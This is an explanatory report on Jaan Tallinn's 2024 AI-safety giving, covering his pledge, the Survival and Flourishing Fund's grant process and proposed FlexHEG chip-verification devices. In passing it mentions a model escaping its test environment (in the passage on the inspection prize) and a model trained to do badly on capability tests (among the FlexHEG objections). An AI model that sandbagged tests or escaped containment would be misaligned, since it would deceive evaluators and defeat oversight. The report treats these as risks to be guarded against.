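# Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy: totals, grant channels, recipients and the pledge

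## What Tallinn reported for 2024 and how it compares with his pledge

Jaan Tallinn (born 1972) is an Estonian programmer and investor, and one of the largest individual donors to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. He was a founding engineer of Skype and earlier worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, which both study threats to humanity's survival. TIME magazine cited his role in both when it named him to its 2026 list of influential philanthropists, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*.

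In April 2025, Tallinn reported that his donations had funded $51 million of grants in 2024, the last year of his five-year pledge. He owed at least $42 million for that year under the pledge.

Tallinn's wealth came first from Skype, which eBay bought for $2.6 billion in 2005, and later from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021 while looking for investors, and the stake has since made Tallinn a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn made his pledge in 2020, before that investment, and set its size by the price of ether (ETH), the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network.

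Tallinn gives to AI safety because he thinks AI could end the human species. In a BBC interview summarised in Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), he said this could happen within years if the technology slips out of human control. He worries that developers increasingly use AI to make AI more capable, which makes progress self-reinforcing. He called for a moratorium on training further models, though people could keep using existing ones. The moratorium would also stop such training at Anthropic, in which he is a major investor.

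The same priority appears in his replies to readers of his annual donation reports. Under the 2023 figures, he wrote that the first task was to "slow down the extinction race", and to do it quickly, because success would allow time for more deliberate projects. Under the 2020 figures, he ranked research on extending human life below what he called civilisation's life extension, but said he was happy to fund both. When another reader asked why a European spent so much of his money in the United States, Tallinn answered that the options were there and that habit played a part. He said that when he first took an interest in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few people in Oxford.

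### The fund and the company behind it

Tallinn gives much of the money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a self-described "virtual fund" that he helped to start. SFF collects applications from organisations, has a changing group of independent assessors evaluate them, and recommends grants, which donors then pay. Tallinn's published priorities guide the assessors, but they are free to back applications outside those priorities and sometimes do.

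SFF began in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit which had received the money for it from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had co-founded the nonprofit, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. He also helped develop the S-Process, which SFF uses to turn evaluators' numerical estimates of the value of extra funding into grant amounts.

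A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), builds the software for this and runs the operations. It also processes some grants itself, including those from SFF's Initiative Committee, a small group that recommends grants outside the S-Process. For other grants, SFF has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity that holds the money while SFF recommends where it should go.

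### The 2024 figures

Tallinn reported $51 million in endpoint grants for 2024 and another $2.0 million for administration and developing philanthropic software. He published the figures on 23 April 2025 in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk.

An endpoint grant is money that reaches an organisation or person doing the work, not money that moves between funds or pays for running the grant-making. When SFF began, roughly $2 million went from Tallinn to the Berkeley nonprofit and then to SFF, which existed to pass money on to others. Adding up every transfer along that chain would give about $6 million of "grants" for $2 million of actual support. Counting only the last transfer avoids this.

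It is not always clear which gifts belong in the total. Tallinn's $22 million for 2021 included $1.9 million to organisations that make their own grants, among them the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future. He said at the time that some of this probably should not count, but he left it in because he was far enough above his commitment for it not to matter. Without the $1.9 million, his total would have been $20.1 million, still above his minimum of $14.4 million.

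The $2.0 million in the 2024 report is excluded for a different reason. It covers overhead and software, so no applicant receives it as a grant. Including it brings Tallinn's spending for the year to $53 million, of which it makes up a little under 4%. Excluding it is the stricter choice because only grants then count toward his pledge, though he would have met the pledge either way.

The $51 million is Tallinn's own count. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview*, he told a reader that he had just spent several days writing code to combine and clean his donation data, so the totals appear to come from records he assembles himself. He also seems to assign a grant to the year he made it rather than the year the money arrived, since his figure for early 2025 left out "2024 grants that were slow to disburse". Some of the $51 million may therefore have reached its recipients only in 2025.

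### How the pledge worked

Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, announced a commitment covering 2020 to 2024 and a page explaining his policies on giving. The rule he applied in his later reports was this:

annual minimum = 20,000 × the lowest price of ether in that year

The lowest price in 2024 was $2,100, so the minimum was 20,000 × $2,100 = $42 million. Grants of $51 million exceeded it by $9 million, or about 21%.

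Tallinn gave himself a good deal of protection by using the year's lowest price rather than the average price or the price on a fixed date. A donor who holds 20,000 ether can sell it on any day of the year and get at least the pledged minimum, before tax and fees, because no day's price is below the year's lowest. If the market crashes in November, his obligation falls too, whereas a pledge of a fixed number of dollars would have left him exposed to the crash.

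This protection disadvantages the organisations that hope for grants. The minimum is not certain until 31 December, and until then it can only fall. A rise in ether's price increases the obligation only after a delay, because it leaves the current year's low unchanged. In 2023, for example, the minimum could not be much above $23.9 million from the first day of January, because ether had ended 2022 at $1,195.68. It came out at $23.8 million. Ether's gains during 2023 raised only the next year's minimum, when the lowest price was $2,100.

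In 2021 and 2022, the two middle years of the pledge, this floor was much lower than one based on ether's average price. Ether averaged $2,779 in 2021, which would make 20,000 ether worth about $55.6 million. At that year's lowest price, $718.11, the pledge came to $14.4 million, roughly a quarter of that value. In 2022 the average price was $1,982, which would give $39.6 million, and the pledged minimum was $19.9 million, about half as much.

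Tallinn gave around $22 million in 2021 and $23 million in 2022, meeting his pledge in both years. If the pledge had been based on average ether prices, he would have fallen short by $33.6 million in 2021 and nearly $17 million in 2022. His 2024 total would have covered 20,000 ether at any average price up to $2,550.

Tallinn was open about this simple rule, and he printed the price and the multiplication in his reports from 2021 onwards, so anyone could check them. In his report on 2021, he also gave a practical reason for not spending as fast as ether rose: SFF's S-Process could not by itself handle the amounts involved if the price held. He mentioned a substantial charitable project, still under way, that he had left out of the year's total and might report retroactively. Still, anyone who reads "20,000 ether a year" as a promise to give away what 20,000 ether were typically worth will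 overestimate the commitment in those years by a factor of two to four.

The phrase "lowest price" is also ambiguous. For 2022 Tallinn used $993.64, but daily trading data for that year include a low of $881.96, which would have reduced the minimum from $19.9 million to $17.6 million. Tallinn's figure is probably the lowest closing price and the other the lowest price at any point in a trading day, though prices also differ between exchanges. His figure set the higher minimum, and his grants exceeded it.

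### Five years against the minimum

The table shows each year's grants and the minimum for that year. The last column is calculated from the other figures. For 2022 and 2023 it uses the amounts net of overhead, because Tallinn reported 2024 that way.

| Year | Endpoint grants | Lowest ether price | Pledged minimum | Grants above minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.3M | — | about $2M | about 100% |
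| 2021 | $22M | $718.11 | $14.4M | 53% |
| 2022 | $23M ($22.9M without administration) | $993.64 | $19.9M | 15% |
| 2023 | $44M ($43.2M without software and administration) | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | 82% |
| 2024 | $51M | $2,100.00 | $42.0M | 21% |

For 2020, Tallinn wrote only that he had given about twice his minimum, and the $2 million in the table is calculated from that.

Tallinn described the $44 million for 2023 as endpoint grants, but it included software development and administrative costs, which he left out of the 2024 headline figure of $51 million. Without those costs, the 2023 total was $43.2 million, so grants rose by 18% in 2024, slightly more than a comparison of the two headline figures would show. The costs grew faster, from around $0.8 million to $2.0 million.

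Grants rose every year, increasing about fivefold between 2020 and 2021, only slightly in 2022, nearly twofold in 2023 and by 18% in 2024. The pledged minimum moved differently because it depended on ether's lowest price each year. It rose 38% in 2022, even though ether's average price fell 29%, because the 2022 low was still above the 2021 low, which came before most of the 2021 boom.

This also explains why 2024, the largest year in dollars, has one of the thinner margins. The minimum rose by 76%, from $23.8 million in 2023 to $42 million in 2024, while grants grew far more slowly, so Tallinn's margin shrank from $19.4 million to $9 million. If he had repeated his 2023 giving, he would have cleared the 2024 minimum by $1.2 million. He called the 2024 result comfortable, and it was, but the pledge had become a real constraint, which it had not been in 2023.

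For the four years with a known price, Tallinn's pledged minimums total $100 million and his reported endpoint grants total about $139 million, again using the net figures for 2022 and 2023. Including 2020 brings his reported endpoint grants over the whole pledge to roughly $143 million.

### Giving after the pledge

Tallinn's pledge ended with 2024, but he wrote that his philanthropy would continue. He reported making more than $4 million of endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's SFF round. The $10 million is a minimum for one channel in one year, so it is not comparable with the pledge's annual minimum.

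He also defended the matching pledge, a new feature of the 2025 round in which a recipient is promised extra money to match what it raises from other donors, up to a set amount. Applicants could ignore it. Tallinn called it an experiment meant to get them to look for money more widely, because SFF's funds had become "ridiculously contested". Twelve evaluators advised Tallinn as the round's funder, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

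A reader of the 2024 overview asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for the endgame, given how soon he expected powerful AI. He replied that he had no plan. He wrote that his forecasts were quite uncertain and that, even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". By that account, more urgency would not automatically lead to more grants, because good uses for the money are also limited.

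By February 2026, Tallinn had posted neither an overview of his 2025 giving nor a second multi-year pledge on his LessWrong page. The missing overview means little, since he published the previous five between late April and late May. The missing pledge matters more to the organisations he funds. From 2020 to 2024 they could estimate at least a rough minimum for his giving, but since then he has committed money round by round and project by project.

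The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects to distribute $63.64 million in connection with its main 2026 round, more than twice the top of its original estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Tallinn is funding the round with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The entries in SFF's list add up to about $25 million outright from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz. The list also marks about $9 million in additions to Tallinn's grants, which are probably matching pledges. His part of this round is therefore somewhere between half and two-thirds of what he reported for all of 2024, before counting anything he gives by other routes.

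He has also promised money for a prize that SFC is offering to set up inspections between leading AI companies, in which they would check one another's security under independent supervision before releasing new models. The inspections are aimed at accidents such as a model escaping from its test environment. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more at a matching rate of one to two with other funders. If that means he gives one dollar for every two from them, the full match would bring in $10 million from others and raise the prize to $20 million, the top of SFC's announced range.

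## How the 2024 grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its money

SFF expected to distribute $19.86 million in connection with its main grant round of 2024, about 39% of the $51 million that Tallinn reported for the year. Twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, advised him on the round's grants. Each rated the applicants numerically and separately, without voting or agreeing on a common ranking. SFF's software then converted the ratings into grants through the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process").

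### From numbers to grants

A Recommender gives each applicant a marginal utility function, which describes how much good each further dollar would do. The first $50,000 might save a small research group from closing, so a Recommender would value those dollars highly. Another $50,000 might only pay for a nicer office. The function therefore usually falls as the grant grows.

Tallinn, as the funder, enters a similar function for each Recommender, based on how much he values letting that person direct each additional dollar. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), these inputs let the participants simulate many ways to delegate the money. The Recommenders discuss the applications over several meetings and revise their functions as they go. Tallinn can also revise his, and in 2024 he could adjust the final amounts.

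Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI and was one of the twelve Recommenders, described how the allocation works in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). The software takes the Recommenders in turn and gives each one's next $1,000 to the applicant for which that person values it most, given what every applicant has received so far. This continues until all the Recommenders have spent their budgets.

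Here is an invented example with two Recommenders, Ann and Ben, and two applicants, a lab and an institute. L and I are the amounts that the lab and the institute have received so far, in thousands of dollars.

| | Value of the next dollar to the lab | Value of the next dollar to the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 − 0.2L | 4 − 0.05I |
| Ben | 0 | 8 − 0.1I |

Suppose the funder's choices give Ann $40,000 to allocate and Ben $20,000. For the first 20 turns, Ann gives to the lab and Ben to the institute. Ben then runs out of money, and each applicant has $20,000. Ann keeps giving to the lab until it has $35,000. She then values another dollar to the lab at 3 (10 − 0.2 × 35), the same as another dollar to the institute (4 − 0.05 × 20). She gives $1,000 of her last $5,000 to the lab and $4,000 to the institute, which keeps the two values equal. The lab ends up with $36,000 and the institute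 with $24,000.

Discussion can change this result. If Ben persuades Ann that the lab could use at most $25,000, half of what she had assumed, her function for the lab becomes 10 − 0.4L. The lab then gets $20,000 and the institute $40,000. The funder can also change the result: if he keeps Ann's original numbers but gives her only $10,000 and Ben $50,000, the lab gets $10,000 and the institute $50,000.

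In the original case, Ben's zero does not reduce the lab's grant, because Ann's enthusiasm is enough to fund it. SFF designed the process to favour applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes moderately.

The functions also became more flexible. When Mowshowitz first served as a Recommender, in 2021, he could set only the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curve's bend between them. A request for $500,000 stretched the whole curve, making even the first $100,000 easier to win. By 2024 Recommenders could build the function from straight segments, so they could value the first $100,000 highly and the rest at almost nothing. Mowshowitz guessed that asking for more still helped applicants on average, though less than before.

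### Three panels and an average

Earlier rounds had a single panel. SFF kept it in 2024 as the Main Track, with six Recommenders, and added a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track with three Recommenders each. Applicants could flag their applications for one of the two new tracks, but every eligible application went to all three tracks.

SFF created the new tracks because it thought a search for bipartisan consensus could neglect values championed mainly by the left or mainly by the right, even if everyone would benefit from them. According to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024), the Freedom Track was for work that protects free speech, privacy, private property and freedom of association. It also covered work supporting the sovereignty of self-governing territories, so that different places can try different rules for technology. The Fairness Track was for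 work that gives the global majority more power over AI, resists monopolies in its development, prevents abuses arising from discrimination, and widens representation in AI governance. SFF said it did not intend either track to support left-wing or right-wing politics in general.

The special panels had some discretion in practice. Mowshowitz, who sat on the Freedom Track, asked how much weight to give freedom and learned that it should count alongside other considerations. He moved the few applications that made a strong case about freedom up his list and otherwise backed whatever seemed best to him.

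The other new feature was the synthetic mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator whose functions are the equally weighted average of everyone else's. In the invented example, it would value the institute's first dollar at 6 and the lab's at 5, so it would fund the institute first. It can help applicants that many people rate fairly well but nobody ranks first. Three recipients got their whole recommendation from it: The Future Society ($97,000), Pour Demain ($70,000) and the History Lab at Columbia University ($27,000).

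The table shows the results. The last two columns are calculated from SFF's figures.

| Track | SFF's estimate | Recommended | Share of total | Average per Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $3M–$10M | $11.78M | 62% | $1.96M |
| Freedom | $1M–$3M | $3.29M | 17% | $1.10M |
| Fairness | $1M–$3M | $2.26M | 12% | $0.75M |
| Synthetic mean | — | $1.69M | 9% | $1.69M |
| Total | $5M–$15M | $19.01M | 100% | — |

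The simulated evaluator thus directed more money than the average human on either special track.

A recipient's grant is the sum of the four recommendations. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, received:

$71,000 (Main) + $352,000 (Freedom) + $0 (Fairness) + $82,000 (synthetic mean) = $505,000

SFF had already paid $190,000 of this, which left $315,000. The Freedom Track supplied 70% of the total. Mowshowitz described the project in a later post as his clearest case for funding, so he was probably one of its champions.

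The main 2024 round was well above SFF's estimate but less than half the size of the two 2023 rounds combined. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* put those two rounds at about $42 million, including $9.6 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, had organised. Tallinn's total giving still rose in 2024, so a larger share of it probably went through other channels.

### Speculation Grants

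In 2024, for the first time, applicants had to win a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration. SFF makes these fast grants before the Recommenders finish their work. About 40 people, called Speculators, approve them from individual budgets funded entirely by Tallinn. The budgets totaled about $20 million by February 2025, up from $4 million when the program began, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*.

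A Speculation Grant works as an advance. Suppose an applicant has already received Y dollars and the round recommends Z. The applicant then receives another Z − Y dollars if Z is larger, and nothing more otherwise, but never has to pay anything back.

The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University benefited most from this rule. It had received $480,000 in advance and kept all of it, although the round recommended only $32,000. The $448,000 difference is more than half of the $0.85 million that SFF paid above its final recommendations, and six other recipients account for the rest. Adding the $0.85 million to the $19.01 million recommended gives the $19.86 million that SFF expected to distribute.

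The Recommenders probably had doubts about more than $0.85 million of the early grants. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applicants to evaluate that had each received at least $10,000 in Speculation Grants, but SFF's list shows such grants for only 71 recipients. The other applicants presumably kept their advances despite getting no recommendation. The $0.85 million does not include those advances, because it is the total for seven cases on the list.

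Speculators have a reason to choose well because SFF adjusts their budgets according to how highly the next round's Recommenders value their grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator with a budget of $200,000 approves a grant of $50,000, leaving $150,000. The Recommenders, using their functions, later value the grant as highly as $33,000 of the best-spent dollars in the round. Tallinn chooses to credit three times that value, so $99,000 goes back into the budget, raising it to $249,000. If the Recommenders considered the grant worthless, nothing would go back into the budget.

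Mowshowitz thought the requirement greatly raised the quality of applications. It also gave the Speculators a lot of influence over which applicants get considered. Recommenders could still look at applicants without a Speculation Grant, and the Fairness Track evidently did. Eight of the 14 recipients it funded have no Speculation Grant in SFF's list, and they received 83% of the track's money.

### Time, disagreement and the funder's last word

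The Recommenders had very little time for the sums involved. They met three or four times, for three hours each, and Mowshowitz estimated that about $1 million depended on his decisions alone. He worked more hours than he had agreed to and still compared the process to "blitz chess". For most applicants, he read the application once and glanced at some of the supporting documents. He rarely gave even the promising ones more than a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes.

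He admitted that this favoured insiders. He was most confident when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, or when he could check an impressive achievement himself. He tried to correct for this bias but doubted he had done enough.

The twelve Recommenders could divide the work, since an applicant needed to convince only one of them to look closely and support the application, and SFF required them only to skim each application that had a Speculation Grant. The new tracks made this harder, because Mowshowitz could compare notes with only two colleagues. Needing only one supporter also didn't help an outsider much if none of the twelve had time to look closely.

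The panels also disagreed widely about whom to fund. Only three of the 80 recipients in SFF's list received money from both the Fairness and Freedom Tracks: FAR AI, which does safety research; the Tarbell Fellowship, for journalists who cover AI; and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Those two tracks together recommended $57,000 for the three, while the Main Track recommended $1.86 million. The Fairness Track's choices overlapped least with the others', and about 93% of its money went to nine recipients that neither of the other tracks funded. By contrast, 21 of the Freedom Track's 43 recipients also received money from the Main Track.

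SFF partly wanted such disagreement, since special panels that picked the Main Track's favourites would have added little. But it also means a grant can go ahead over strong objections. Two Recommenders publicly disendorsed the $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, all of which came from the Freedom Track. Larks, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that an application one evaluator really likes will get funded even if the others dislike it, unless they can change that person's mind. This helps unusual projects that a committee would reject, but it offers less protection against projects that most of the panel considers harmful.

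Larks also thinks the process gives evaluators less incentive to be dishonest than other systems do. Recommenders can still act strategically, since they can save money by leaving an applicant for someone else to fund. Mowshowitz marked down programmes that train new researchers partly because he expected others to rate them highly. MATS Research, one of those programmes, got its entire $639,000 from the Main Track.

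Tallinn makes the final decisions. He helps choose the Recommenders, decides how far to defer to each one, and can make grants that the process did not endorse. SFF presents this freedom as deliberate, since the process is meant to inform funders rather than bind them. This is reasonable because the money is his, but it means the results are not a fully independent assessment of the applicants. SFF lists only the final amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much he changed.

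### Conflicts of interest

The Freedom Track recommended $33,000 for the Balsa Policy Institute, a small nonprofit that Mowshowitz leads. Its first target is the Jones Act, a US law that restricts shipping between American ports. Balsa received nothing from the other two tracks or the synthetic mean.

In the second round of 2021, SFF's Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start and voted on them. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not fund it or otherwise take part in the discussion. If the same rule applied in 2024, the $33,000 came from the track's other two members, Nell Watson and a person who chose to remain anonymous.

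There is no public confirmation that Mowshowitz stood aside on Balsa. His post on the 2024 process does not mention Balsa, and *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) lists him as its leader but does not explain how the round handled its application. In the same post, he discloses a conflict of interest over Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, because he has long-standing ties to its staff and sits on the board of the related Center for Applied Rationality.

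A second case may have arisen on the same panel. The Freedom Track alone recommended $38,000 for a project on psychological manipulation by AI at the organisation EURAIO. Mowshowitz names its leader as "Neil Watson", probably a misspelling of Nell Watson, and writes that he was excited to help fund it. This would be expected under a recusal rule, which passes the decision to the other members, but on a panel of three that leaves two close colleagues to decide. The two grants make up only about 2% of the track's money.

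Speculation Grants raise the same question with larger amounts. Oliver Habryka, who co-designed the programme and is one of its Speculators, also leads Lightcone, which had received $420,000 in Speculation Grants. SFF's list does not name the people who approved each grant, so it doesn't show whether he had any part in Lightcone's grants. At least four of the twelve Recommenders were also Speculators by early 2025. As a safeguard, the software leaves out a Speculator's own scores when it values that person's past grants.

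### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

SFF kept the three tracks in 2025 and recommended $34.33 million, 81% more than in 2024. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes about $29 million of this to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity.

About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges. Applicants that accepted a pledge got a boost in the S-Process, because the software counted the outside money they would have to raise as part of the grant's effect. This makes Tallinn's money go further, but it also favours organisations good at fundraising. The total for 2025 is less certain than 2024's because some of the pledges may never be paid out.

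The tracks also became less meaningful, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledged that Recommenders had substantially crossed the boundaries between them. Freedom Track Recommenders directed $13.99 million, more than four times as much as in 2024, but applications aimed at freedom alone received only $1.11 million. Fairness Track Recommenders directed $1.8 million, less than the year before. The fund also changed the synthetic mean, weighting the functions so that each Recommender had equal influence on the average.

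For 2026, SFF added three themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. It estimated that its rounds would distribute a total of $20 million to $40 million, but the main round alone went well beyond that once Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. They often give very different amounts to the same organisation. SFF's list shows Oath Technologies receiving $2.73 million from Tallinn and $243,000 from Moskovitz, and Dovetail receiving $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz.

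## Grants outside the main round: the Initiative Committee and the chip-hardware round

In 2024, SFF also began recommending grants that nobody had applied for. Its list has 28 such entries for that year, all from Tallinn. They total $16.6 million, about a third of the $51 million he reported. He gave another $2.7 million through a separate round for research on AI chip hardware.

### The Initiative Committee

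The 28 grants came from the Initiative Committee, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced in 2024. Tallinn discusses possible grants with Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, a software engineer who also advises SFF, and with two to five other people, who are anonymous and vote to approve or reject each grant. SFF's *Initiative Committee* page does not give the number of votes a grant needs.

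The Initiative Committee works from priorities that Tallinn and Critch wrote. It approaches people who could advance these priorities and offers them either general funding or money for a project the committee has thought of. It does not take applications. People can email suggestions, but SFF does not promise to read every message and normally does not reply. It advises people with proposals to apply to an ordinary round instead.

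The largest grant, $4 million, went to Mila, the Montreal AI research institute founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. SFF doesn't name the programme's leader in its entry, but this was probably Bengio's own work on AI safety. The grant made up almost a quarter of the committee's total and was about two and a half times the size of the largest grant in the main round.

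The other recipients included the Signal Foundation, which develops the encrypted messaging app Signal and received $1 million. An AI safety project at HitRecord, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company, received two grants, of $700,000 and $500,000. Both were for "general support", so it is unclear what the project was supposed to produce. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, received $300,000 for research and analysis relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports of advanced chips. The smallest grant was $16,000 to top up a scholarship for Haydn Belfield, who studies the international governance of dangerous technologies.

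Some of the grants had little direct connection to AI safety. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, received $300,000. Rootclaim, a company that estimates the probability of competing explanations for disputed events, received $400,000.

Mowshowitz received $200,000 as an "unconditional gift" in the same year he advised Tallinn as a Recommender. The list doesn't show whether the gift came before or after that work, or whether the two were related.

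The total may be $100,000 too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists two identical $100,000 grants to Jacob Lagerros for prototyping chip-security devices, and these could be one payment entered twice.

### How the committee compares with the main round

The committee's grants were usually larger than the main round's, with a median of $400,000 compared with about $165,000. Five of its 28 grants were for $1 million or more, while three of the main round's 80 recipients got that much.

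The committee can probably also act faster. Applications to the main round closed on 15 July 2024, and SFF planned to distribute the money by the end of October. The committee has no such timetable and can make a grant as soon as its members agree. But SFF lists only the year of each grant, so outsiders can't check how long each one took.

The committee is much less open to scrutiny than the main round. For the main round, SFF published the names of six of the twelve Recommenders, the amount each track gave each recipient, and which grants a Recommender publicly disendorsed. For the committee's grants, it publishes the recipient, the amount and a purpose, which is often just "general support".

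This secrecy matters little to Tallinn, because he is spending his own money and takes part in the discussions. Other donors have more reason to care if they treat an SFF grant as a sign of quality. A main-round grant usually means that at least one evaluator preferred the recipient to many other applicants. The committee doesn't have to make this comparison, and an organisation its members have never heard of has little chance of reaching them.

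SFF's list already includes grants from the main 2026 round, but it has none from the committee after 2024. SFF warns that recent recommendations may be missing, so the committee may have stopped making grants or may have made some that it hasn't published.

### How a FlexHEG would work

Four of the committee's grants and all of the special round went toward flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. These are proposed security devices for AI chips that could prove how someone has used the chips or block uses that break agreed rules. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, came up with the original concept.

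The device is meant for rivals that don't trust each other. The United States and China, for example, might both want to limit the training of dangerous models, but neither would accept a limit without knowing that the other was keeping to it. Ordinary inspections could answer that question but might also expose military or commercial secrets. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose that the chips themselves provide the proof, in these steps:

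1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a second chip called the guarantee processor.
2. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which keeps track of the work.
3. The guarantee processor issues "receipts" for this work and signs them with a secret key, so that others can check that they came from a genuine device.
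4. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system wipes the key. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.
5. If the device is set to enforce rules, the guarantee processor blocks computations that break them. The power to change the rules could lie with the chip's owner or with a group of states. The chip could also stop working if it missed a regular update, for instance every three months.

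Receipts from many chips can be combined into a single claim that reveals very little. Suppose a treaty limits the training of any model to 10²⁵ calculations, and three groups of chips have done 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ calculations for the same model. The guarantee processors add these to get 9 × 10²⁴ and issue a receipt showing only that the total is below 10²⁵. The developer has then proved that it kept to the limit without disclosing the total.

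Proving that no other large model exists is harder, because the developer would have to account for everything its chips could have done. If a data centre can do 100 units of work in a month, its receipts must cover all 100, including idle time, and show that none of them contributed to a forbidden model. This works only if the other side knows about every relevant chip, so Petrie and colleagues expect that an international body would have to monitor chip factories and keep a register of powerful chips.

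The device could also give a rough location. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

Companies could use the same technology to test models in private. An evaluator would learn a model's score without seeing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the developer wouldn't see the test questions. Customers abroad could also run a company's model on sealed chips without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards.

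### Objections to FlexHEGs

No finished FlexHEG exists yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes FlexHEGs as conceptual and recommends working in parallel on simpler tools, such as licences that chips could check offline. The people who proposed FlexHEGs also acknowledge many of the problems.

The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by governments with physical possession of the chips. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) for the chip round, it doesn't have to be unbreakable. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so it may be enough if each one is expensive to open and the attempt often fails. This argument is good where cheating requires many chips, but weaker where the device is supposed to keep a model secret, because an attacker might need to open only a few chips to steal the model.

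A chip also can't detect what people intend to do with its results. A search for security flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests of its abilities. Petrie and colleagues suggest combining FlexHEGs with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. That would help, but it gives up some of the privacy that makes the device attractive.

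The proposers have already given up part of the original idea. Dalrymple imagined a device that enforced the rules by itself, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. In its 2024 call, SFF still presented this as an advantage and said that local checks would remove the need for chip registries and even human inspections. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that early versions would probably need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of owners and locations.

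Governments could also abuse a worldwide mechanism for controlling computers by using it for censorship or political control. Petrie and colleagues reply that the system could require several major states to approve every rule, which would make it hard for one of them to pursue its own aims. This would protect states from each other better than it would protect people from a rule that all those states support. Dalrymple's version would have limited what future rules could contain, but the 2025 proposal describes this as infeasible for early devices. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely in advance and write the lowest layer of software without a mistake, since nobody could change it later.

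A safer option is to use the devices only for verification, with no forced updates. Governments would gain no direct power to switch chips off, but the devices could only help reveal violations, not prevent them.

States might also leave the agreement. Even with enforcement on the chips, a country with its own factories could start making ordinary chips again. Petrie and colleagues used a simple game-theory model to estimate when staying would be worthwhile. They found that an agreement could be stable if three conditions held:

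- A state that broke it would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race for dominance.
- Developing AI without coordination would carry at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
- Winning would be less than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of these limits. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. The expected value of breaking the agreement is then:

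0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

This is almost the same as the value of staying. If the government thinks the risk of catastrophe is only 1%, the value of leaving rises to about 1.11, which gives the government a reason to cheat. The agreement therefore depends on governments believing that uncontrolled AI is dangerous, and chips cannot create that belief.

Time may be the most practical difficulty. The proposers expect a secure version to take several years, and it could arrive after the most dangerous systems. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers quicker routes, such as adding parts to existing chips, changing only their software, or using a server's network card as the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues hoped that US export rules called the AI Diffusion Framework would create early demand for such features, but the government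 withdrew them in May 2025.

### The 2024 chip round

SFF wanted to speed this up. It invited applications until 6 October 2024. Most projects would start from a concept or a laboratory test, and SFF asked them to build, within 12 months, a prototype that worked in realistic conditions. It also said it might pay extra for finishing early.

Companies, charities and individuals could all apply, and they didn't need a Speculation Grant. By default, grantees had to publish their designs and software for free reuse, so that everyone could check them. SFF allowed exceptions for parts such as tamper detectors, where publication could help attackers. It also welcomed projects that challenged the assumptions behind FlexHEGs, though it referred applicants' questions to "Nora", probably Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal.

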